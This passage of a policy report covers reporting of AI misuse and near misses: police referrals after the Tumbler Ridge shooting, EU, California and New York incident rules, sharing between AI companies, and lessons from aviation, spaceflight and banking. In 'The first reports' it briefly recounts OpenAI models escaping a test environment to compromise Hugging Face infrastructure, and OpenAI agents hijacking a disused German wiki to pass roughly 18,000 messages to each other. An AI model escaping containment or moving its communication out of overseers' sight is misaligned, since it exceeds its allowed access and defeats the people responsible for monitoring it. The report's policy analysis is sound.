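He also told ChatGPT that he wanted to understand where his desire to kill people came from. A reviewer could read that as a warning, or as a request for help from someone frightened by his own thoughts. If people like him believe that such messages will be reported to the police, some will stop sending them. They would lose a chance to be told to see a doctor, and the company would no longer know about them.

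If publicity leads people to stop confiding in chatbots, that could cancel out the benefit of a lower threshold. Suppose 100 future attackers confide in a chatbot, and the present rule catches 50% of those who confide, while a looser rule would catch 70%. If the publicity leads 30 of the 100 to keep quiet, the looser rule would catch 49 of the remaining 70, one fewer than the present rule catches now. These numbers are invented, and the most important unknown in this argument is how many people would keep quiet. Some might also move to a model on their own computer, where nobody reads the conversation.

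Police attention is also limited. If most referrals produce nothing useful, officers may start to treat them all as unimportant, which is already a problem with child-safety reports.

These are good reasons to set the threshold for a police referral well above the one for a human review. The case for requiring a date or a complete plan is much weaker, because victims are the people most likely to be hurt by such a strict rule, and they have no say in the company's policy. It is also odd for a private company to make this trade-off alone, particularly when its alerts pass through the FBI to police in countries with very different laws.

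### Whether monitoring creates a duty to act

The province's first claim against OpenAI relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court case. A patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens somebody must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Sharma notes that no court has yet applied this duty to an AI company.

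The analogy has weaknesses. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge the danger, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and learns about them almost entirely through software. *Tarasoff* also involved an identifiable victim, while OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent plan. But the comparison is stronger when trained reviewers have read a user's conversations than when only a filter has flagged the user. It is stronger still if, as alleged, reviewers recommended a referral.

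*Tarasoff* also shows the limits of a referral. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. To win, the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases will probably have to show that a warning would have made a difference. The shooter's earlier contacts with the police could help either side, since they might suggest that officers would have taken a new report seriously or that the police had already done what they could.

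Some of the other claims rest on different facts. One is that OpenAI negligently entrusted ChatGPT to a user it had already banned, which will be harder to prove if the company did not know who was behind the second account. Another is that OpenAI aided and abetted a mass shooting. According to Sharma, that claim depends on actual knowledge and intent, which the province has so far pleaded on "information and belief", meaning without direct proof.

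The claim that OpenAI publicly promised to look for threats and then did it badly may have the widest consequences. If courts accept it, a company that monitors its users and publishes a referral policy could face more liability than one that does neither. Companies might respond by keeping fewer conversations, promising less or avoiding written assessments. That would leave them without the records they need to recognise a returning user.

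Liability could also lead companies to refer too many users. A company that can lose a lawsuit only for staying silent has a strong incentive to refer doubtful cases and let the police assess them. A law could reduce both problems by requiring large AI companies to have a competent review process and protecting them from liability for honest decisions made under it, whether or not they referred the user. A company could still follow the process mechanically and miss users it should have referred, so someone outside the company would need to audit a sample of its decisions.

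British Columbia is suing OpenAI under California's common law. The province passed special statutes to support its suits against the tobacco and opioid industries over public costs, but no such law supports this one. It wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a replacement school, among other things, and has not named a sum.

The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general also wrote to the federal government seeking legislation to make people accountable for AI under criminal law. Such a law would differ from a duty to report threats, because it might punish executives for what their chatbot did but still leave a company free to ban a dangerous user without telling anyone.

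Prosecutors elsewhere are already testing existing criminal law. In April 2026, Florida authorities opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over whether ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the information ChatGPT gave was already publicly available.

One advantage of a legal standard over OpenAI's own policy is that it could cover several companies at once. Anthropic told government authorities about the virus research platform described earlier, but that was an organised service with dozens of users. It is harder to decide what to do about one unhappy person with a violent fantasy. If companies handle such cases differently, a user whom one company would report could have the same conversation with another without being reported.

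## Reporting to regulators and sharing with other companies

Unlike the police, who need to identify a dangerous user, regulators and other AI companies can often use a report that names nobody. They mainly want to know what the user tried, what stopped the attempt, and whether it could work elsewhere.

Suppose a user with laboratory training spends three weeks asking a company's best model to help make a virus more dangerous. The model refuses some of the requests, a filter stops the rest, and the company bans the account. The user learns nothing useful and no one is harmed. The company would probably not have to file an incident report under the rules on serious AI incidents in force in the EU and California, or under New York's, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

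### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Under Recital 115, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duty arises when the development or use of a model "causes a serious incident". Companies can meet the duty by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose rules on incidents appear in the Future of Life Institute's unofficial copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

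A company that signs the Code reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, and to national authorities where applicable. It must report if its model's involvement directly or indirectly "led to" a listed harm, or if it suspects this with reasonable likelihood. The deadline runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
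- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

In the invented case, the model led to none of these, so no deadline applies. Suppose the user then turned to a rival's model, made the virus and killed someone. The first company could argue that its model had no part in the death. It would hold the best early evidence but have no clear duty to disclose it. The rival would have to report the death without knowing about the three weeks of blocked requests.

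The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The invented case may fit this definition. Under the Code, companies should consider near misses when they identify a model's risks, and review their safety framework if near misses suggest that those risks are unacceptable. They should also include any connected near misses when they report a serious incident.

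If a near miss materially undermines a company's argument that a model is safe enough, the company must update the model's safety report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it, even if no serious incident has occurred. An attempt that the safeguards stopped completely is more likely to support the company's argument than to undermine it, so the AI Office is more likely to hear about an attempt that nearly got through or a sudden run of similar attempts.

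The Code also acknowledges that information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered or lost by the time a company learns of the harm. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but this helps little if the company deleted the early conversations after 30 days because no harm had yet occurred.

### California and New York

The California law SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, they have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if it presents an imminent threat.

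The law mainly addresses catastrophic risks. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises these as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crime by an autonomous AI, or loss of control. A dangerous virus could meet that threshold. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies need not tell the office about a danger to the public, even a specific and substantial one resulting from a catastrophic risk. A fully blocked attempt is at most a danger, so companies almost certainly don't have to report it. The 24-hour rule does not change this, because it applies only to events that already count as incidents.

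Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. That duty covers only risks from the company's internal use of its models, so the summaries would not include misuse by customers.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* describes the amended law as closer to California's. The law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, write that this period starts once the company determines that "a critical safety incident has occurred". If a company does not regard a blocked attempt as an incident, the 72 hours never start. What counts as an incident may become clearer, since a new state office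 will have the power to make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | EU Code | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| What triggers a report | The model led to a listed harm | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
| Who receives it | AI Office and national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new state office |
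| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| The fully blocked virus attempt | Outside, though it could appear in a model's safety report | Almost certainly outside | Probably outside |

The statute texts from Counsel Stack and IRMI, an insurance publisher, show that the two states ask for the same four facts: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither state asks separately what stopped an attempt or whether the person might try again, so even a company that volunteered a blocked attempt might leave out the most useful details.

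China's rules come closer to covering the invented case. According to the Future of Life Institute, which compared AI companies' practices in 2025, China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to report users' misuse as well as unlawful content. A failed attempt could count because the duty to report misuse depends on what the user did. But the rules mainly concern unlawful information. Because China censors political speech, such a broad duty can expose dissidents as well as would-be attackers.

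### The first reports

The first two known reports to the AI Office came from OpenAI, and neither was about misuse by a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office, and argues that future incidents may not be reportable.

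The other report is more relevant to near misses. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a disused website for two months and made about 18,000 posts on it to pass messages to each other. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. TNW points out that no reporting deadline clearly applies to such an event. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report, but would not say when OpenAI sent it.

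Companies will therefore sometimes report an event that did no demonstrable harm. But outside researchers had discovered the wiki, and since August the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A blocked attempt usually leaves nothing for outsiders to find, so companies face much less pressure to report one.

Regulators can also ask companies for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Similar questions about blocked attempts could reveal patterns that no single company would have to report.

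California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents reviewed by the Office of Emergency Services is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A summary with few incidents would be weak evidence that few people had tried to misuse AI.

### Seven choices in designing a system

A government that wanted reports of blocked attempts would have to decide more than the deadline. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* sets out seven dimensions of a reporting system. The last column of the table shows how each could apply to blocked attempts.

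| Dimension | Options | Possible choice for blocked attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding companies accountable | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, companies, employees, outside groups, governments | AI companies report to a body that cannot fine them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Misuse, which mixes safety and security |
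| How far the risk developed | Hazards, situations exposed to a hazard, near misses, harm | Attempts that came close to harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for the most serious, voluntary for others |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing the method with other companies |

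Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Near-miss reporting was usually voluntary, and the same system often took reports of harm. Researchers broadly agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. One hospital study found that 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, so a system that accepted only reports of harm would have missed most of the available lessons.

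These lessons apply only partly to misuse. Wei and Heim studied safety and rights incidents and excluded attacks on AI systems. They caution that sharing details of security weaknesses, and perhaps of misuse, carries risks that sharing details of an ordinary safety hazard does not. For example, a hospital can report a confusing drug label without making the label more likely to confuse others.

The threshold is also harder to set. Read literally, "could have led to harm" might cover more refusals than a regulator could read. A better rule would require a report when the user already had most of what they needed, when only one safeguard was left, or when unrelated accounts tried the same dangerous method.

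Companies can exploit a vague or badly drafted rule. When American states exempted encrypted data from breach notification, some companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. An AI company could similarly avoid reporting by treating 50 linked requests as 50 minor refusals, so a reporting rule should count everything one actor tried as a single attempt.

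### Mandatory, voluntary and mixed systems

Mandatory reporting gives a regulator cases that a company would rather hide, while voluntary reporting can bring in events that no rule anticipated. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues for using both and adding a channel for reports from the public and journalists. It also calls for one national standard, so that reports from different sectors are comparable, and an independent board to investigate the most serious incidents.

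They cite data from hospitals in New York, where the state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over roughly the same period. The legal duty to report may not explain the whole gap, because the voluntary system was meant for cases of death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and the mandatory one may have covered less serious events.

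Dixon and Frase also report that New York used its data to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. These errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. Numbers this small could easily fall by chance, so the case for mandatory reporting rests more on how much it reveals than on proof that it prevents harm.

In a mixed system, mandatory, voluntary and public reports would each add something different to the record of AI misuse. A mandatory rule could cover blocked attempts at mass-casualty weapons, which are serious enough to justify the paperwork. Voluntary reports could cover unfamiliar methods that seem minor so far. Members of the public will rarely see a blocked attempt, but they might report the botched and abandoned ones that companies miss, such as a flatmate's failed experiment.

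A mixed system can also create overlapping requirements. Wei and Heim note that 22 American federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements for cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. An AI company that operates in the EU, California and New York must already follow three sets of rules. A common form would reduce the company's costs and give regulators a better chance of noticing the same attacker in several reports.

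### What protects those who report

Companies worry that a report will become evidence against them. The EU Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the AI Office must treat the information as confidential. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares the no-admission rule to European data breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts remain about whether the principle will hold in practice. Under the Code, a regulator could still penalise the conduct that a report describes.

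In California, members of the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, but state legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). In New York, a company reporting on a model that an unrelated party has modified may state in its report what it does not know (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). This matters for open-weight models, whose developers may learn of misuse only from the news. According to IRMI, private individuals cannot sue under New York's act, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

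American aviation offers stronger protection. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the voluntary reporting system and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar NASA programme, so legal protection alone does not persuade companies to take part.

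Removing names would also work less well for AI than for aviation. One pilot among many thousands is hard to identify, but if only 5 to 15 companies have to report, a description of the model or the filter may reveal which company filed the report. Confidentiality would therefore depend mainly on limiting who can read the reports.

Limited immunity is easiest to justify for a fully blocked attempt, because there is no victim whose claim it would weaken. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. A law could keep a company's report on a blocked attempt out of court while still letting anyone the same user later harmed obtain the underlying conversations. Without that access, a company in OpenAI's position after Tumbler Ridge could file a report and use it to withhold its records from the victims' families.

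Individual employees need protection too, especially if managers decide not to report. SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that outside firms hired to test models get no protection from retaliation, even though they may be the first to discover that a blocked method works on a slightly different model.

### When an actor changes company

A report to a regulator may take days or weeks to help anyone, while a blocked user can open an account with a rival in minutes. Companies can warn each other faster. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, announced an information-sharing agreement in 2025 whose signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, it covers three kinds of information:

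- flaws that could compromise an AI system's safety or security
- threats involving unauthorised access to advanced models or manipulation of them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society

A new way to get around a safeguard fits this agreement well. The invented case fits less clearly, because asking a dangerous question and being refused may not count as unauthorised access or manipulation. The Future of Life Institute said the details of how companies use the agreement were unclear, so it is hard to know whether members would share such a case.

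Companies sometimes share information about particular actors. OpenAI did so with the Kenyan influence operation, and Anthropic did so with the biology platform, whose operator already had another model ready to use. Such a warning works only if the other model's developer receives it, acts on it and can cut off the actor's access, which it cannot do if the actor runs the model on their own computer. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, the developer of Grok, systematically shares incident data with other companies.

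Companies that share email addresses or payment card details may miss an organised group, which can replace these more easily than it can change its aim and habits. But a description of the group's aim and habits would match more innocent people.

Suppose one company shares a list of 1,000 banned users, of whom 50 are real attackers. If three other companies automatically ban everyone on the list, 950 innocent people lose access to all four services because of one company's mistakes. If the other companies instead use the list only to decide which of their own users to check, they can still catch some of the 50 attackers without locking out the innocent users.

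A company that sends a warning should also state what it saw and how sure it was, so that two companies do not treat each other's warnings as independent evidence.

### The costs of sharing

Competition law restricts some agreements between rivals, and a shared list of people to refuse service could look like a joint boycott. Sharing details about unreleased models could also help companies coordinate their products. Wei and Heim say policymakers should clarify how antitrust law affects sharing safety information. Until they do, companies face less legal risk if they share methods and evidence and each decides separately whom to ban.

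Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing names than to sharing methods. A scientist whose grant application triggers a filter might accept that one company's staff will read it, but would have good reason to object if other companies and several governments received it too. The EU Code lets companies redact incident reports where other EU laws require it. In the invented case, the company could tell a regulator what kind of virus work was involved, which model was used and which safeguard stopped the attempt. The regulator could then ask for the user's identity only if there were signs of continued danger.

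Honest reporting can also hurt a company commercially. Better monitoring finds more attempts, so a careful company may look more dangerous to customers and investors than a careless rival. A regulator that publishes the number of attempts each company reports should therefore also publish how well each company detects test cases.

The most serious risk of publishing a report is that attackers can learn from it. It may show that a method nearly worked, which filter caught it, or which model is easiest to misuse. The EU Code allows companies to remove details from the public summaries of their safety reports when publication would weaken a safeguard, while the AI Office still sees the full version. A similar arrangement would suit blocked attempts. The company would give the regulator the full case, share the method with other companies that can test for it, and publish only a general description.

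Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to help, because they cannot look for a pattern that nobody has described to them. Outside researchers found the German wiki when OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had not. Some of the risk from publication fades once companies have fixed a weakness and tested their current models against it, because an account of the old attempt is then less useful to an attacker. However, the fix will not reach copies of older open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

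## How near-miss systems fail

Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone will learn from them. Aviation, spaceflight, child protection and banking have run reporting systems for decades, and the failures of those systems are better documented than any in AI. In some cases, the people who needed a warning never received it. In others, they had the information but did not analyse it, misread it, or had too much of it to use.

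### Warnings that stop at one company

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. The crew descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996).

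United had recently started a programme that encouraged crews to report safety problems anonymously, and the crew used it. They had misunderstood their clearance in the same way the TWA crew later did (Jackman, 2016, *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years*). United warned its other pilots and told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. But there was no established way to warn pilots at other airlines quickly.

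The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report helps explain why a second crew made the same mistake. The government chart's side view of the approach showed the 1,800-foot altitude but omitted an earlier point, Round Hill, and the minimum altitudes on the routes leading to it. The controllers' radar map also omitted Round Hill because the updated version had not arrived. Pilots testified that they had grown used to controllers guiding them and often did not know exactly where they were relative to the ground. FAA witnesses replied that the pilot was still responsible for staying clear of the ground.

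The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures as early as 1967, so the regulator had heard concerns from two organisations before the crash. Asking a few TWA pilots that autumn whether they knew about the hazard at Dulles could have revealed that United's warning had not reached them.

About five months after the crash, the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report problems, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. It then handed the work to NASA, whose voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976. In its first 20 years, the system processed more than 338,000 reports and issued more than 2,500 alerts, or about one for every 135 reports. Alerts in mid-1996 included warnings about confusing taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport and a faulty autopilot part in a Boeing 747.

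The system still received many more reports from some groups than others. Of the 2,568 reports that arrived in March 1996, 71% came from airline pilots and only 3% from controllers. There are fewer controllers than airline pilots, but a misunderstanding like the one at Dulles involves both, and pilots' reports give only one side of it.

An AI company that discovers a dangerous method and warns only its own staff would repeat United's experience. The industry's main remedy so far is the information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum. To know whether a warning worked, the sender would also need the other companies to confirm that they had tested their models against the method.

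### Data that nobody put together

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was flying a published route beside the Potomac River, and the route passed under the approach to one of the runways. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) gave Congress the safety board's analysis of the accident. A helicopter over the river's eastern bank at the recommended maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner landing on that runway. The gap would be even smaller if the helicopter strayed towards the middle.

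Authorities had plenty of data about close encounters between aircraft. The collision investigators examined six systems that collected reports from people and four that recorded aircraft movements. The table gives the main figures from *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026).

| Source | What it recorded near the airport | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
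| Reports from pilots, controllers and others | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | More than 18 a year |
| Collision-avoidance equipment | Instructions to a crew to avoid another aircraft | 15 a month |
| An FAA risk-assessment tool | An aeroplane and a helicopter within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| An FAA flight-tracking system | An aeroplane and a helicopter within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
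| The same flight-tracking system | An aeroplane and a helicopter within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |

The radio station KBIA (2025) reported 15,214 close encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, or about one for every 62 commercial take-offs and landings. In 85 of them, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. People who relied on voluntary reports would have heard of only one or two close calls a month, of any severity.

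Close encounters had no standard definition, and the first estimates after the accident conflicted. The authorities had not used some of the systems to track encounters. The army's safety database contained no near misses around the airport. The army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know that 49% of those on this route had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off airliners' collision warnings.

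According to Gizmodo, investigators told a hearing that the near-collisions had been reviewed case by case. This makes it easy to explain each one by its own circumstances, such as a pilot who flew too high or a busy controller. When the safety board mapped the encounters, it found clusters in several places, including the site of the accident.

Some people had noticed the danger without a map. The voluntary reports described radio problems, helicopters above their recommended altitude, and one controller doing two jobs, all of which were present in the collision. A working group had proposed changes to the route, but the FAA did not adopt them. Staff also feared retaliation for raising safety problems. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the FAA for placing the route so close to the approach, failing to review the routes and data regularly, and failing to act on recommendations.

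The number of encounters looks more damning in hindsight than it might have at the time. Busy airspace always produces some, and a count from one airport does not show whether it is unusually dangerous. But 75 feet was clearly too small a gap, even without statistics. FAA rules also required an annual review of each helicopter route chart, and the agency could not produce any for Washington, which was another sign that the system was failing. The FAA had evidence that it did not examine, as did the Japanese officials who put the fluid from Kameido in a refrigerator.

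This failure could occur at an AI company if reviewers close conversations one at a time and never notice that 50 unrelated accounts have tried the same method. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is one attempt to combine such cases. The FAA removed the dangerous section of the route within two months of the collision. It also searched its existing data for conflicts on helicopter routes at other airports and found several hazards. The published analysis left out Reagan National, which the FAA later said it had studied separately.

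### Survival taken as proof of safety

NASA lost two space shuttles to faults it had seen before. *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing seven people, because hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Vice recounts that NASA managers had known since 1977 that the seals performed poorly in the cold, and that engineers had found damaged seals after earlier launches. *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, also killing seven, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights that landed safely.

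The evening before *Challenger*'s launch, managers and engineers discussed whether cold weather had damaged seals in the past. They compared the temperatures on flights with damage but left out the flights without any. The presidential commission on the accident later looked at every launch and concluded that damage was almost certain when the joint was colder than 65°F (18°C). It was close to freezing on the morning of *Challenger*'s launch. Including the flights without damage would have made the pattern much easier to see.

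The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of a fault the "normalization of deviance". Homendy applies the idea to Washington, where controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see airliners and keep clear of them. This worked so often that people began to skip steps. In November 2024, inspectors heard controllers tell arriving crews that a helicopter pilot had them in sight before the pilot had reported seeing anything. An army instructor admitted he sometimes answered before he had spotted an aircraft, if he knew it was far away. On the night of the collision, the helicopter crew twice told the controller they could see the airliner before they hit it.

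*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested how people judge near misses. Students and NASA staff and contractors read about a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, and then rated the manager. Their ratings were similar after a near miss and a success but significantly different after a failure, although luck had made the difference between the near miss and the failure.

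In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near miss made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This suggests that they had not simply learned from the good outcome that the danger was smaller. The experiments cannot show how large the effect would be in a real organisation, where colleagues can object and a manager has more time to think. But the ratings by NASA staff are a reason to doubt that experience with risky projects is enough to prevent the error.

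A safe outcome should be reassuring when it is the only new information. Suppose engineers think a part is equally likely to be sound, with a 10% chance of failing on each flight, or defective, with a 40% chance. They therefore estimate a 25% risk of failure on the next flight. If they learn only that the flight landed safely, their estimate for the following one should fall to 22%, because a sound part is more likely to survive.

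Suppose they inspect the part and find damage, which appears after 20% of safe flights with a sound part and 80% with a defective one. Their estimate should rise to 32%. A safe landing that would be mildly reassuring without an inspection is therefore worrying once an inspection finds damage.

How people see a near miss also affects the risks they take. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that, with hazards such as hurricanes, people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and were more willing to take precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. According to a summary on PreventionWeb, people with different experiences of near misses can judge the same facts about a hazard differently, and research is needed on what happens when such people have to decide together, as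 an AI company's safety staff and executives often do.

A sign of this failure is that people keep relaxing a limit because nothing went wrong the last time they broke it. An AI company is most at risk of it when deciding whether its safeguards are good enough, because it can easily present every blocked attempt as a success. Nuclear regulators try to avoid this mistake by scoring how close each event came to an accident. An easier remedy is to require every case report to state what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed.

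### More reports than anyone can use

American companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports on to the police. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, 69% more than the 75,027 it filed in the same period a year earlier.

Neither number shows how many offenders there were. OpenAI (2025) says it may file several reports about the same user or image. It also counts supplementary reports, which it sends when it has more information about the worst cases, such as the continuing abuse of a child. A rise could come from more offenders, better detection or more reports per offender. The published totals also leave out how many reports helped the police find an offender or protect a child.

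OpenAI alone sent about 700 reports a day in early 2026. At ten minutes each, reading six months of reports at that rate would take about 21,000 hours, or roughly 20 people working full time for those six months. Reviewers who cannot keep up have to decide which reports to read first. If a report contains little more than an image and an account name, they may have no good way to tell whether it concerns a child in immediate danger or another copy of an old picture.

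Air traffic control offers better evidence of how people respond when most warnings are useless. A controller's screen flashes and an alarm sounds when two aircraft may be on course to collide. Homendy cites a study of 607 such alerts at 22 facilities, which estimated that 81% to 87% were nuisances. Controllers near airports did not respond to 44% of the alerts, and no errors followed in those cases. When they did act, they usually did so before the alert went off.

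Ignoring most of these alerts was therefore right, and that is how people learn to ignore the rare one that matters. In the half hour before the Washington collision, an alert sounded in the background of 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. The controller still responded to the last one within about six seconds, so little suggests that too many alerts caused this accident. But every alert looked the same, whether the danger was seconds away or the aircraft were already turning apart. The safety board recommended alerts that show how serious the conflict is.

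A reporting system has this problem when nobody acts on a growing share of its reports, or when the people who receive them don't know what happened to last month's. The queue of flagged conversations at an AI company is most at risk, followed by the police units that receive the company's referrals. The child-protection clearing house now lets companies combine reports about the same viral image or event into one. An AI company that keeps one record per actor could similarly rank each record in its queue by the most serious item in it.

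### Reports filed for self-protection

Banks in the United States must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, when they suspect money laundering or certain other crimes. The law protects a bank from lawsuits over a report and forbids the bank to tell the customer about it. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls, which had left many suspicious transactions unreported.

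A compliance officer who is unsure about a customer has much to lose by not filing a suspicious activity report and very little to lose by filing one. Officers therefore tend to file when in doubt, which bankers call defensive filing. American financial institutions now send FinCEN more than four million of these reports a year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that filing a report costs a bank $1,000 in staff time, and that failing to report a real crime costs it $2 million on average, counting the cases nobody discovers. Filing is then cheaper whenever the chance that the crime is real is above 1 in 2,000. If the average cost of failing to report rises to $10 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000.

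The bank's calculation leaves out the time investigators spend reading the extra reports and the harm to innocent customers, who may lose their accounts without learning why. A larger fine, meant to make banks more careful, can therefore make the useful reports harder to find.

One sign of defensive reporting is that a bank explains at length why it has met its legal duty but says little about why the customer's behaviour is suspicious. Another is a steady rise in filings without a rise in the number that investigators use. Volume alone does not prove that most reports are defensive, because a report that nobody acted on may help to solve a case three years later, when investigators search old reports for a new suspect.

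*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite rules. The threat of a fine can discourage people from reporting to a voluntary system, and it can make them report too much to a mandatory one, as the banks show.

Defensive reporting is most likely to affect an AI company's police referrals, especially since the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. An unnecessary referral may also do more harm than an unnecessary bank report, because the police may visit the user immediately instead of storing the information.

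In 2020, Congress tried to improve banks' suspicious activity reports by telling FinCEN to inform banks periodically, where practicable, which reports had been useful to investigators. AI companies would benefit from the same feedback. If a company learned that the police had found nothing in 95 of its last 100 referrals, it could tighten its criteria, or at least explain why the other five justified making all 100.

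### Evidence that near-miss reporting works

Near-miss systems can collect useful information. At Washington, the voluntary reports covered only a small share of the close encounters but described several of the problems that later contributed to the collision. Yet Yorio and Moore's study of American mines, discussed earlier, found that events without injuries were weakly associated with a higher risk of deaths at the same mine a year later.

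Wei and Heim cite evidence that a mature reporting system can capture most of the events it is meant to capture. One study estimated that the FAA heard about 91% of commercial aircraft's collisions with birds and other animals. Most reports came through one channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. However, these were actual collisions, which leave physical evidence, such as feathers and dents, that near misses and abandoned misuse attempts do not.

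Showing that reporting prevents harm is much harder. NASA wrote in 1996 that its system had saved lives "without any doubt", but gave no measurement. An alert about a confusing sign probably prevents some accidents, and the system issued 2,500 alerts over 20 years. But airlines and regulators made many other improvements in those decades. The Flight Safety Foundation calls equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground a key contributor to the dramatic decline in fatal accidents. Such a warning might have saved Flight 514 even if nobody had passed on United's report.

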